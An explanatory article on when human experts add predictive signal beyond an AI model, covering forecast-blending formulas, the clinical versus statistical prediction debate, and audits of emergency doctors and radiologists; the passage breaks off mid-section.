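# When expert judgment improves on a capable AI model

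## What it means for an expert to add signal

On many questions, people can now get a judgment from both an AI model and a human specialist. A hospital can run a scan through an algorithm and also pay a radiologist to read it. A manufacturer can forecast next month's sales by computer and then let a planner change the number. Companies that build AI models pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to grade the models' writing. In each case, someone has to decide whether the specialist's judgment is still worth having once they have the model's output. Psychologists were already debating a version of this problem in the 1950s, when the model was a formula that a clerk could work out by hand.

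An expert adds signal when combining their judgment with the model's answer gives a better result than the model's answer alone. This can happen even when the expert is less accurate overall, because their judgment may still contain information that the model's answer lacks. A model's higher score is therefore not enough reason to drop the expert.

The standard of comparison for the second question is the model baseline, which is the best result the available AI model gives alone on the same cases, with the inputs it would have in use. An expert's added value is any improvement over that baseline from using the expert's judgment as well. Signal is information in a judgment that helps predict the right answer. An expert can have plenty of signal but no added value if the model's answer already contains all of that signal. Complementarity means that a human and a model together do better than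 either does alone. When the model is the stronger of the two, complementarity and added value are the same.

### An expert who loses and still helps

An invented example in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows that the two questions can have different answers. An outcome Y is the sum of X, U and some random noise. The model's only input is X, while the expert can see both X and U. U is therefore side information, meaning facts about a case that the expert can see and the model does not have.

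The expert uses her advantage crudely. She notices only whether X and U are each positive or negative, and her forecast is the sum of the two signs plus some random error of her own. The model makes the best possible use of X, which in this setting means forecasting X itself.

Alur and colleagues simulated a version in which X ranges from −2 to 2, U ranges from −1 to 1, and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The model's mean squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. Part of the expert's error comes from scale, because she forecasts only plus or minus one, but even the best linear rescaling of her forecasts reduced her error only to 1.92, still well above the model's. Her forecast nevertheless carries the sign of U, which no model trained on X could supply, because X and U are unrelated in this example.

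Alur and colleagues include a second expert for contrast. He looks only at X, and his forecast is the sign of X plus random error. Under the same assumptions, his mean squared error is also 2.67, so a ranking by accuracy would show the two experts as equals. But mixing 21% of the first expert's forecast with 79% of the model's lowers the squared error from 1.33 to about 1.23, while no weighted average of the second expert's forecast and the model's does better than the model alone.

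The two kinds of expert differ in error correlation, the degree to which expert and model are wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. Alur and colleagues then built a statistical test that can tell the two kinds apart in real data, where nobody has recorded U, and tried it on emergency doctors.

### How much weight the expert earns

Forecasting researchers worked out the arithmetic of mixing two estimates in the 1960s. Suppose that the model and the expert both estimate the same quantity and that both are unbiased, meaning right on average. Write s_m for the typical size of the model's error (its standard deviation), s_e for the expert's, and r for the correlation between the two. Give the expert a weight of w and the model the remaining 1 − w. The error variance of the blend is then

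w²·s_e² + (1 − w)²·s_m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_e·s_m

and it is smallest when

w = (s_m² − r·s_e·s_m) / (s_e² + s_m² − 2r·s_e·s_m).

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two estimates, so it is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. The sign of the expert's weight therefore depends on the numerator, and the weight is positive only if r is below s_m/s_e.

Suppose the model's typical error is 1, the expert's is 1.5, and the correlation r between their errors is 0.4. The threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and r is below it, so the expert adds signal. Her best weight is about 0.20, and including her cuts the error variance by a modest 8% or so, even though she is less accurate than the model. Now suppose a new model has a typical error of 0.5 and r stays at 0.4. The threshold drops to 0.33, so the expert no longer adds signal, although her own accuracy hasn't changed.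 The formula gives her a weight of about −0.03, which would mean moving the estimate very slightly away from hers, but in practice that is zero.

The same rule accounts for the two experts in the X and U example:

| Forecaster | Squared error alone | Error correlation with the model | Best weight | Squared error of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with X | 1.33 | – | – | – |
| Expert who sees X and U | 2.67 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 1.23 |
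| Expert who sees only X | 2.67 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.33 |

The threshold for both experts is 0.71, and the second expert is exactly at it. If a model already makes the best possible use of X, its errors are unrelated to anything a person could work out from X, so every unbiased expert who relies on X alone is exactly at the threshold, regardless of skill. Real models do not make full use of their inputs, so a real expert could fall below the threshold without any side information, by reading the same file better.

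The step from the old model to the new one held r fixed, but r may change. The direction depends on what the new model does better. If it learns to read X perfectly, its remaining errors are about U. An expert who sees U makes her mistakes elsewhere, so r can fall as the model improves. If the new model also takes U as an input, the expert loses her advantage.

Whether an expert adds signal to a model depends on the direction of their disagreements as much as the size. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2026 paper on the geometry of blending human and AI predictions, demonstrates this with a simulation. It starts from an ordinary prediction algorithm for Californian house prices and adds synthetic humans, whose forecasts differ from the algorithm's by a chosen distance in a chosen direction. When the differences ran in the same direction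 as the algorithm's errors, or at right angles to them, the best blend was the algorithm alone. Complementarity, where a blend beats both the human and the algorithm, appeared only when the differences ran against the errors and were large enough. Some small corrective differences made the human better than the algorithm, and the best blend was then the human alone. Disagreement with a model is therefore not evidence of added value until someone has checked whether it tends to correct the model's errors.

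All of this assumes that someone knows r and the two error sizes, but often nobody does. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who knows how good her own forecasts are but not how good the AI's are. If she knew everything, any information in the AI's forecast beyond her own would help her. Without that knowledge, she can still guarantee an improvement if the AI's forecast has at least some minimum relation to the truth and the two sets of errors are not positively correlated. If they are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only if the AI is good enough, and she is bad enough, to make up for the overlap. The mathematics is symmetric, so the result applies equally to someone who trusts a model but is unsure of the expert. Byun and Wilder found positively correlated errors between human and language-model predictions on forecasting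 and social science benchmarks. Prompts that told the model to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

People also misjudge how much of a second opinion is new information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person with correlation neglect, who treats the AI's advice as independent of what she already knows when it partly repeats that knowledge. Complementarity, where the two together do better than either alone, then occurs only if the AI's ability falls within a certain range. Below that range, her misuse of the advice does more harm than its information does good, and above it, the AI does better without her. The range narrows as the AI's information overlaps more with hers, and with enough overlap it disappears.

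Even a real reduction in error may not help the person who has to act, because a slightly better estimate may not change their decision.

### Five places the added value could come from

If an expert clears the threshold, it must be because of what she knows or how she works. Five explanations are plausible, and some should remain true for much longer than others as models improve.

Side information is the most straightforward way for an expert to add signal. A doctor may have watched the patient walk into the room, or a planner may have taken a call that morning from a customer whose warehouse flooded. A better model can't remove this advantage if its inputs neither contain the fact nor allow it to be inferred. Once the planner types the news into a text box, though, it becomes part of the model's inputs, X, and is no longer side information. The model baseline therefore has to specify the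 inputs the model would have in use. Otherwise, an expert can look indispensable only because the researchers withheld some of those inputs.

The second way an expert might add signal is by drawing a better conclusion than the model from the same information. This is probably what most people mean by expertise. It is also the advantage most vulnerable to AI progress, because developers are trying to improve their models' reasoning.

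An expert can also add signal if she makes mistakes on different cases from the model, even though she is no better informed or wiser and may be much less accurate overall. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI rater and groups of human raters checked the factual accuracy of sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the humans' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, but overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when the humans were given the cases on which the AI was least confident.

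Knowledge of unwritten local requirements differs from side information because it concerns what the task demands rather than the facts of the case. Code can run perfectly and still be unacceptable to the team that has to maintain it, for reasons nobody on the team wrote down. Some of those reasons only occur to people when they see a violation, so it is hard to put them all in the prompt beforehand.

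The last candidate is authority to say what a good answer is. Some questions have no right answer until a person with standing decides, such as how much risk a patient will accept or which of two sound summaries serves the client. The weighting rule doesn't help in such cases. It needs a reference answer, the label or outcome used to judge both parties' answers, and if the expert's own decision is the reference answer, her error is zero by construction. A study that scores an expert against her own decision therefore can't measure her accuracy, though someone may still need to make that decision.

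### The older dispute over clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists debated much of this before computers were involved. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways to make a forecast about a person, such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. In the clinical method, a trained professional weighs the evidence in their head, while the statistical method puts it through a fixed formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, and the formula did as well or better in every one, even though many of the formulas were far from the best available.

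In a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a review of 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician over statistical prediction.

Meehl allowed an exception. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula. A broken leg is ideal side information because it is easy to see, almost settles the question, and is too rare for the formula to include. But in a 1989 review of the field, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl observed that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula found too many exceptions and ended up less accurate than if they had always followed it. They also held that a fair comparison must give both methods the same data. This is a good way to test which method makes better use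 of a given file, but it excludes side information by design.

Most of that literature compared experts with models to see which predicted better. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tested whether a model and a manager together beat the better of the two. In five business forecasting situations, they separated out the part of the managers' judgment that they attributed to intuition. The combination did better in all five. On average it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09, a 16% improvement on the best single input. They also defended weighting the model and the manager equally, a rule of thumb that doesn't require estimating the error of either.

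Simple averages have a good record in forecasting because the ideal weights have to be estimated from past cases, and people often do this badly. But equal weights work well only when the expert and the model are about equally accurate. In the earlier numerical example, where the model's typical error was 1, the expert's 1.5 and the correlation 0.4, a half-and-half average would have made the error variance about 11% higher than the model's alone. At that correlation, averaging improves on the model only while the expert's typical error is less than about 1.4 times the model's. In 1990, managers' judgment was being combined with what Blattberg and Hoch called "simple database models". With the improved model, whose typical error was 0.5, the same half-and-half average would have about three times the error variance of the model alone.

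### What the experiments show on average

The broadest evidence on modern systems comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept only those that reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues put the comparisons on a common scale, Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

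On average, the combination of human and AI did clearly better than the human alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, produced both results on different tasks, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone.

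Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Another possible reason is that the human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied. A person who is better than the AI and has the final say can ignore its advice and still do as well as she would alone. If the AI is better, ignoring it makes the result worse, and when she overrules it she has to be right more often than her overall record would suggest.

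Those experiments mostly predate the spread of large language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI in October 2026, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people without it (g = 0.53). Only 171 of those comparisons, fewer than one in ten, also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). The remaining comparisons cannot show whether the people added anything to the AI. The review also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it must be well behind those of late 2026.

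*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the first meta-analysis, argues that the experiments gave people little chance to learn how to work with the AI and adapt, so the losses may not reveal much about human judgment. That seems a reasonable objection to treating −0.23 as fixed.

The bigger difficulty in using this figure to judge which expertise helps is that it averages over tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that 97.7% of the variation in their results came from something other than sampling error. The participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers. In the Cabrera experiment, the person and AI together scored four points below the better of the two on hotel reviews and nine points above on birds, so the average describes neither task. The meta-analysis coded many features of each experiment, including the type of participant,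 the type of data and whether the AI gave explanations, but not whether the person had facts about the case that the AI lacked. Its data therefore would not distinguish a doctor with the patient in front of her from a doctor with only the same printout as the AI.

A loss also doesn't show that the people had no signal to add. When people decide after seeing the AI's answer, the final score depends on both what they knew and how well they used the advice. The reviewers who lowered the score from the AI's 73% to 69% may have had no signal about fake hotel reviews, or they may have had some and lost it by overruling the AI in the wrong cases. To find out which, an experimenter has to collect their judgments before they see the AI's answer, then check whether those judgments help on the cases the AI gets wrong.

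## Emergency doctors and a risk score for bleeding

Hospital records contain thousands of emergency doctors' decisions to admit patients or send them home, along with the patients' outcomes a month later. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur and colleagues used such records to ask whether doctors know something that no algorithm could learn from the same inputs.

A patient with acute gastrointestinal bleeding may arrive vomiting blood or passing black stools, and the doctor has to decide whether the bleeding is serious enough to admit the patient. Finding the source for certain takes an endoscopy or colonoscopy, which is invasive and expensive. Doctors therefore screen patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which turns nine facts about the patient into a number from 0 to 23.

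### The null hypothesis

Write X for the inputs, Ŷ for the doctor's decision (1 for admit, 0 for send home) and Y for the outcome (1 if the patient turned out to need the hospital). The null hypothesis is

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

or, in words, that the doctor's decision is independent of the outcome given the inputs. Among patients with the same inputs, knowing whom the doctor admitted would then say nothing more about who got worse.

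Even a very good doctor can satisfy this hypothesis. If she applied the score perfectly, for example, X would determine all her decisions. The hypothesis can also hold for a doctor who looked at the score before deciding, because anything she took from it came from X. This avoids the problem with experiments in which people see the AI's answer first.

The hypothesis also covers every possible algorithm that uses those inputs. Any such algorithm, whether a points formula or a huge neural network, must give two patients with the same inputs the same answer.

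### Swapping decisions within pairs

Suppose two women arrive with identical values on all nine inputs. The doctor admits the first and sends the second home. The first needs an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, and the second recovers. The squared error of the two decisions is (1 − 1)² + (0 − 0)² = 0. If the doctor had sent the first home and admitted the second, and the outcomes had been the same, the error would have been (0 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² = 2.

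If the doctor knew nothing beyond the inputs, the swapped arrangement was just as likely as the real one. A single pair is weak evidence, since a doctor who tossed a coin to choose which woman to admit would be right half the time. But if doctors were right about nearly every pair in a large set, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

The full procedure, which Alur and colleagues call ExpertTest, goes like this:

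1. Find L pairs of patients with identical inputs, or inputs as close as the data allow, using each patient only once.
2. Compute the loss of the real decisions, for example their total squared error.
3. For each pair, toss a fair coin and swap the two decisions if it lands heads. Then recompute the loss.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are K shuffled datasets.
5. Count the shuffled datasets with a lower loss than the real one, settling ties at random. If there are J of them, the p-value is (J + 1)/(K + 1).

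If the patients in each pair match exactly and all patients are drawn independently from one population, then under the null hypothesis the real dataset is one of K + 1 equally likely arrangements. It should therefore come out best with probability only 1/(K + 1).

Approximate pairs weaken this guarantee. If one patient's pulse is a little faster and doctors lean slightly towards admitting people with a fast pulse, the real arrangement is no longer exactly as likely as the swapped one. Let ε be the largest gap, over all the pairs, between one half and the true probability that the two decisions fell the way they did. The chance of a false rejection is then at most

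α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L

where α is the false-rejection rate with exact pairs. With 1,000 pairs, an ε of 0.00001 adds at most one percentage point. An ε of 0.001 could add as many as 63, although that is a worst case. More pairs make the test more sensitive, but once the exact matches run out, each additional pair is a poorer match and the bound gets worse.

### What happened to 3,617 patients

The study covers 3,617 patients. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) adds that these patients came to one of three hospitals in a large academic health system between 2014 and 2018. The nine inputs are blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black tarry stools, fainting and sex, each reduced to a few categories.

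A patient had an adverse outcome if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding while in hospital, died within 30 days of the emergency visit, or went home and came back as an inpatient within 30 days. A purely diagnostic endoscopy didn't count. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome.

The table compares the doctors with rules that admit everyone above a given score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome whom the rule admits, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it sends home.

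| Rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here, because admitting nobody would have been right 58% of the time. The doctors were right 55% of the time, compared with 79% for a rule based on the score. But that rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who went on to have an adverse outcome, while the doctors sent home about 1% of them. At the doctors' sensitivity, the score has no advantage. It does better at the next threshold, where it loses about one percentage point of sensitivity and gains nine points of specificity.

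In a random 80% of the sample, 2,893 patients had only 669 different sets of inputs, so they could form at least 1,112 pairs with identical inputs. When the test was run with 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps raised the loss and 2 lowered it (p < 0.001).

The other 956 swaps made no difference, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. The result therefore rests on 44 pairs, with 42 good calls by the doctors and two bad ones. A typical shuffle would reverse about 21 of the good calls and one of the bad ones. The p-value understates the evidence because it can't go below 1/(K + 1), however strong the data are. If each of the 44 pairs had been a coin toss, the doctors would have done at least this well about once in 18 billion tries.

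### What the doctors might have known

Rejecting the null shows that the doctors' decisions carried information about the outcomes that was not in these nine inputs, provided the decisions did not themselves cause the outcomes. This also holds for 2026 models that get only the same nine inputs.

But the information could be as simple as the patient's age, exact haemoglobin reading or hospital, all of which a computer could take as inputs. The score doesn't use age, so a doctor who merely tended to admit older patients would pass the test if older patients did worse. The score uses only the band that the haemoglobin reading falls in, while a doctor can see the exact number. And if one of the three hospitals both admitted patients more readily and received sicker ones, decisions and outcomes would be linked within pairs even if no doctor had noticed anything about an individual patient.

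The model baseline for a hospital today would therefore be a model that reads the chart, and the score probably performs much worse than such a model. *A Clustering-Based Machine Learning Approach for Mortality Prediction in Gastrointestinal Bleeding* describes a model that uses 16 clinical and laboratory variables and was tested on 7,166 patients from a different health system. Its area under the curve, the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, was 0.882, against 0.768 for the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Death within 30 days is only one part of the outcome in the doctors' study, so the figures don't carry over directly. Boros, Pintér and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *New machine-learning models outperform conventional risk assessment tools in Gastrointestinal bleeding*. Neither comparison includes doctors, so it is unknown how much of the doctors'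 side information such a model would capture.

Giving the model the whole chart creates a new problem, because the chart contains doctors' judgments. If a worried doctor orders blood for a transfusion, the order enters the chart before the admission decision, and a model can learn that such orders precede bad outcomes. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) explains formally that a model trained to predict outcomes gains from any information about them, and that its objective doesn't distinguish new evidence from a judgment a clinician has already made. If X is that chart, the swapping test might show that the doctor's decision adds nothing. That result wouldn't mean the hospital could do without her, because the model would already be using her judgment.

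### How much the information was worth

A p-value does not measure the size of an effect. In the 2024 follow-up, Alur and colleagues tried to use the doctors' information to improve predictions. They sorted the patients into seven groups whose members are indistinguishable to a whole class of simple models, then predicted outcomes in each group with and without the doctors' decisions. On 724 held-out patients, including the decisions lowered the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily and the improvement was not statistically significant.

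That is less of a contradiction than it seems. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs provided any evidence about the doctors' knowledge, and 724 patients are too few to measure a small gain. The rates in the table also suggest that the doctors' knowledge showed mainly in their discharges. Roughly 3% of the patients they sent home had an adverse outcome, against 48% of those they admitted. A discharge was therefore strong evidence that the patient was safe. Admissions were much less informative because the doctors admitted nearly everyone.

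Alur and colleagues then looked at rules that admit everyone in a group, discharge everyone, or leave the group to the doctors. One rule left a single group to the doctors and automated the other 86% of decisions. Among patients who had no adverse outcome, it cut the share admitted from the doctors' 77.0% to 53.6%, and its sensitivity was 97.4%. Alur and colleagues warn against using it because clinical guidelines recommend a sensitivity of at least 99%. The figures probably also overstate the rule's performance, because they used the same 724 patients to compare 2,187 possible rules and to score them. A more cautious rule automated decisions only for the highest-risk group, 7.6% of patients. Its results matched the doctors' exactly because the doctors had admitted everyone in that group.

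Choosing between such rules depends on how much worse it is to send home someone who is bleeding than to admit someone unnecessarily. ExpertTest doesn't account for this, which Alur and colleagues list as a limitation. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) object to audits of this kind, arguing that information can improve a prediction without changing what anyone does.

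### When the decision changes the outcome

Alur and colleagues also acknowledge that their method treats the doctor's decision as a forecast that doesn't affect the outcome. That assumption is fine for a weather forecast, but admitting a patient puts them in front of a specialist who may then operate. Suppose two patients have the same moderate bleed, and a doctor admits one of them at random. The admitted patient has endoscopic treatment, which counts as an adverse outcome, while the other goes home and heals without it. This pair would be counted with the 42 that favour the doctors, even though the doctor had no basis for choosing between the patients.

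The 2024 paper partly addresses this problem. In these hospitals, a gastrointestinal specialist usually decided on the procedure, rather than the emergency doctor, and the records show which discharged patients came back. Those records should catch most people who were wrongly sent home. The problem remains, however, because the specialist decides whether to treat only after a patient is admitted. How many of the 42 pairs this explains depends on how many treated patients would have recovered without treatment, which no record contains.

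Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty in *Discretion in the Loop*, which studies experts whose purpose is to change the outcome. They adapted the test to advisers at Georgia State University, who met with students and logged which of 20 interventions they had used, such as correcting a class schedule or suggesting career counselling. The researchers paired students with similar backgrounds and swapped the logged interventions within each pair. Five of the 20 interventions were significantly related to students' grades or to whether they stayed enrolled, with corrected p-values between 0.04 and 0.05.

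Three of the five were associated with worse results. That could mean the advice did harm, or that advisers had spotted students in trouble. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on inputs, actions and outcomes alone can't settle such questions, because advisers who target their help expertly and advisers who don't can produce exactly the same records. So they read the advisers' notes. In one case behind the study, an adviser built a schedule from classrooms close together because the student's medical condition made long walks impossible, a need that no enrolment database would have shown.

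The notes are better evidence of expertise than the headline estimate that two-thirds of all interventions were potentially "expertly targeted". That estimate counts every use of an intervention whose type passed the test, including routine uses. The inputs were also limited, mainly to what the university knew when each student enrolled, so an adviser could have passed just by looking at last term's grades, as a doctor could by looking at a patient's age.

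### Replacing the inputs with a prediction

Because the score uses only nine coarse inputs, it is easy to find pairs of patients whose inputs match exactly. If a model also used age, exact laboratory values, a medication list and several pages of notes, no two patients would match, and the bound on false rejections would offer little protection. The bound is weakest for models that use all the available information, which are the models that matter most now.

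Pairs are easier to find if patients are matched on the model's prediction instead of its inputs. The 2024 paper does this with the Glasgow-Blatchford score. At most values of the score, the doctors' decisions still predicted which of the patients with that score would have an adverse outcome. This supports a weaker claim, because a doctor can pass the test by using the nine inputs better than the score does, without any side information. A better formula could remove that advantage.

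In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) go further and try to identify what information the prediction lacks. In their medical example, a vision model estimates the probability of heart dysfunction from a chest X-ray. A language model then reads the radiologist's report and lists findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The method rewards the language model only for findings that would improve the best possible decision by someone who already has the vision model's estimate. To check the method, Guo and colleagues built a version of the task in which the estimate left out two known findings, and the method recovered the missing information.

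A finding extracted in this way is no longer side information, but somebody still had to look at the image and write the report.

Matching patients on a model's predictions also limits the result to that model, so someone has to repeat the test when a better model arrives. The original result holds for anything that uses the nine inputs. Running the test on the bleeding patients would mean giving the whole chart to a current model, pairing patients it rates equally likely to get worse, and checking whether the doctors had still told them apart. Neither analysis of these patients includes such a model.

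## Radiologists reading chest X-rays beside an algorithm

No two chest X-rays match pixel for pixel, so the pair-swapping test that worked on emergency records has no matching pairs to use. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead group patients whom a set of algorithms can't tell apart, even if their X-rays look different to a person, and then check whether a radiologist can tell those patients apart.

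### Groups that look the same to every model

The method starts with a class of models, which might be eight particular programs or every neural network of a certain design. A group of cases looks the same to the class if, within the group, no model's predictions rise or fall with the outcome. Formally, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in the group)| ≤ α

where X is the image, Y is the outcome and α is a small tolerance. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, and it is zero if either of them never changes. A set of X-rays that all the models label "present" therefore qualifies automatically. The models may well be right about most of the set, but their labels can't show which patients are the exceptions.

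Now suppose an expert gives a judgment Ŷ between 0 and 1 for each case in the group. Alur and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts Y from Ŷ, and they prove that, within the group,

squared error of the line + 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ squared error of any model in the class + 2α.

Since no model tracks the outcome inside the group, none can beat a constant forecast of the group's average outcome by more than 2α. The line beats that constant by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of Ŷ. Because Ŷ is between 0 and 1, its variance can't exceed 1/4, which is where the 4 comes from.

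Halving the covariance between an expert's judgment and the outcome cuts the guaranteed improvement to a quarter, because the covariance is squared. If her judgment doesn't covary with the outcome, the line is flat and her judgment doesn't affect the prediction. An expert who is reliably wrong is as useful as one who is reliably right, because the line can slope downwards.

### The 148 X-rays that eight algorithms called positive

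Alur and colleagues tested this on atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Their class of models consisted of eight from the leaderboard of a public competition, all trained on the same 224,316 chest X-rays. Eight radiologists had read a separate set of 500 X-rays. The majority vote of five of them was the reference answer, and the other three were compared with the models. Over all 500 images, these three radiologists and the models did not clearly differ in performance.

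In 148 of the images, or 29.6%, every algorithm said "present". The first radiologist's true positive rate on these was 84.0%, and her true negative rate was 42.9%. The rates for the three readers imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis according to the reference answer and 42 did not, which gives these counts:

| Reader | Correct on the 106 with atelectasis | Correct on the 42 without it | Correct in total |
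|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight algorithms | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this group. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for any reader who gives every patient the same answer. But assigning the group to Radiologist 1 would have produced one more correct answer, and assigning it to Radiologist 2 would have produced nine fewer.

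The radiologists' judgments do contain useful information, but it shows up in the probabilities. When Radiologist 1 said "present", 79% of the patients had atelectasis, and when she said "absent", 49% still had it, about an even chance. The algorithms did not distinguish between these two groups. The covariance between her judgments and the outcome is about 0.055, so the theorem guarantees a reduction in squared error of at least 0.012. Fitting the line to these patients reduces the error by about 0.016, from 0.203 to 0.187, or 8%.

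The three radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did, so their advantage in this group came from reading the same image differently. Because they had no other information about the patients, Alur and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on what radiologists could contribute in practice. A better model could remove this advantage. Even the existing algorithms might remove part of it, because the analysis used only their yes-or-no answers, and the probabilities behind those answers might have separated some of the 148 patients.

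The reference answer is another weak point. Radiologists share training and habits, so a reader and five colleagues may agree about a faint shadow and all be wrong. Some of the readers' apparent signal could come from this kind of agreement.

The pattern was similar for two of the four other conditions in the dataset, fluid around the lungs and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). For each, at least two of the three radiologists did better than the algorithms on a sizable minority of patients. Results for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs suggested the same pattern, but there were too few cases to be sure.

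Eight models are a small class, and a larger class might have left no such group. Alur and colleagues tested this possibility on another task, in which people looked at a photograph of a team and guessed whether the team had solved an escape-room puzzle. This time the class contained every shallow decision tree that uses 33 recorded features of the photograph, such as the number of people in it. The resulting predictor was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. Yet the people's guesses still carried information within every group of photographs that the predictor scored alike. Unlike the radiologists, these people had side information, because they could see the whole photograph.

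### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The radiologists in the atelectasis study did not see the algorithms' answers, although in a hospital they usually would. A radiologist with useful knowledge may still make poor use of a second opinion. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients from Stanford's healthcare system.

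The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on the same X-rays as the eight competition models and used only the image. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would treat or follow up.

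Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The reference answer came from five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital, who had both the X-ray and the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

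The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the curve of 0.85. Agarwal and colleagues used a formula to combine the AI's prediction with the report of a radiologist who had seen the patient's history but not the AI's prediction. This raised the area under the curve to 0.88, so the radiologists' reports added useful information to the AI's predictions.

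Seeing the clinical history reduced radiologists' average error by 4.0%, which Agarwal and colleagues take as evidence that radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks. But the radiologists did not manage to add that information to the AI's predictions themselves. Seeing the predictions moved their probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their average error.

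That seems right, although comparing against the reference answer probably overstates how much the patient's history helped, because the five specialists behind that answer had read the history too. If a note saying "suspected pneumonia" nudged the specialists towards pneumonia, it would have nudged the participants the same way and brought the two groups' answers closer together, whether or not the patient had pneumonia. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other ways of building the reference answer, but changing the cut-off or dropping ambiguous cases doesn't remove a shared influence.

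The effect of AI help, which averaged zero, also varied a lot between radiologists, and about 48% of them improved with it. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the same experiment using all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions, and accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more, presumably because they could better judge when they needed help.

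### Underweighting the AI and counting the image twice

The average effect was near zero because the AI's predictions helped radiologists in some cases and hurt them in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. They became less accurate when the AI was uncertain, and also when they would have been confident without it that nothing was there.

A person who used the AI's prediction perfectly could not, on average, do worse for having seen it. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they revised their views:

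log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from own reading).

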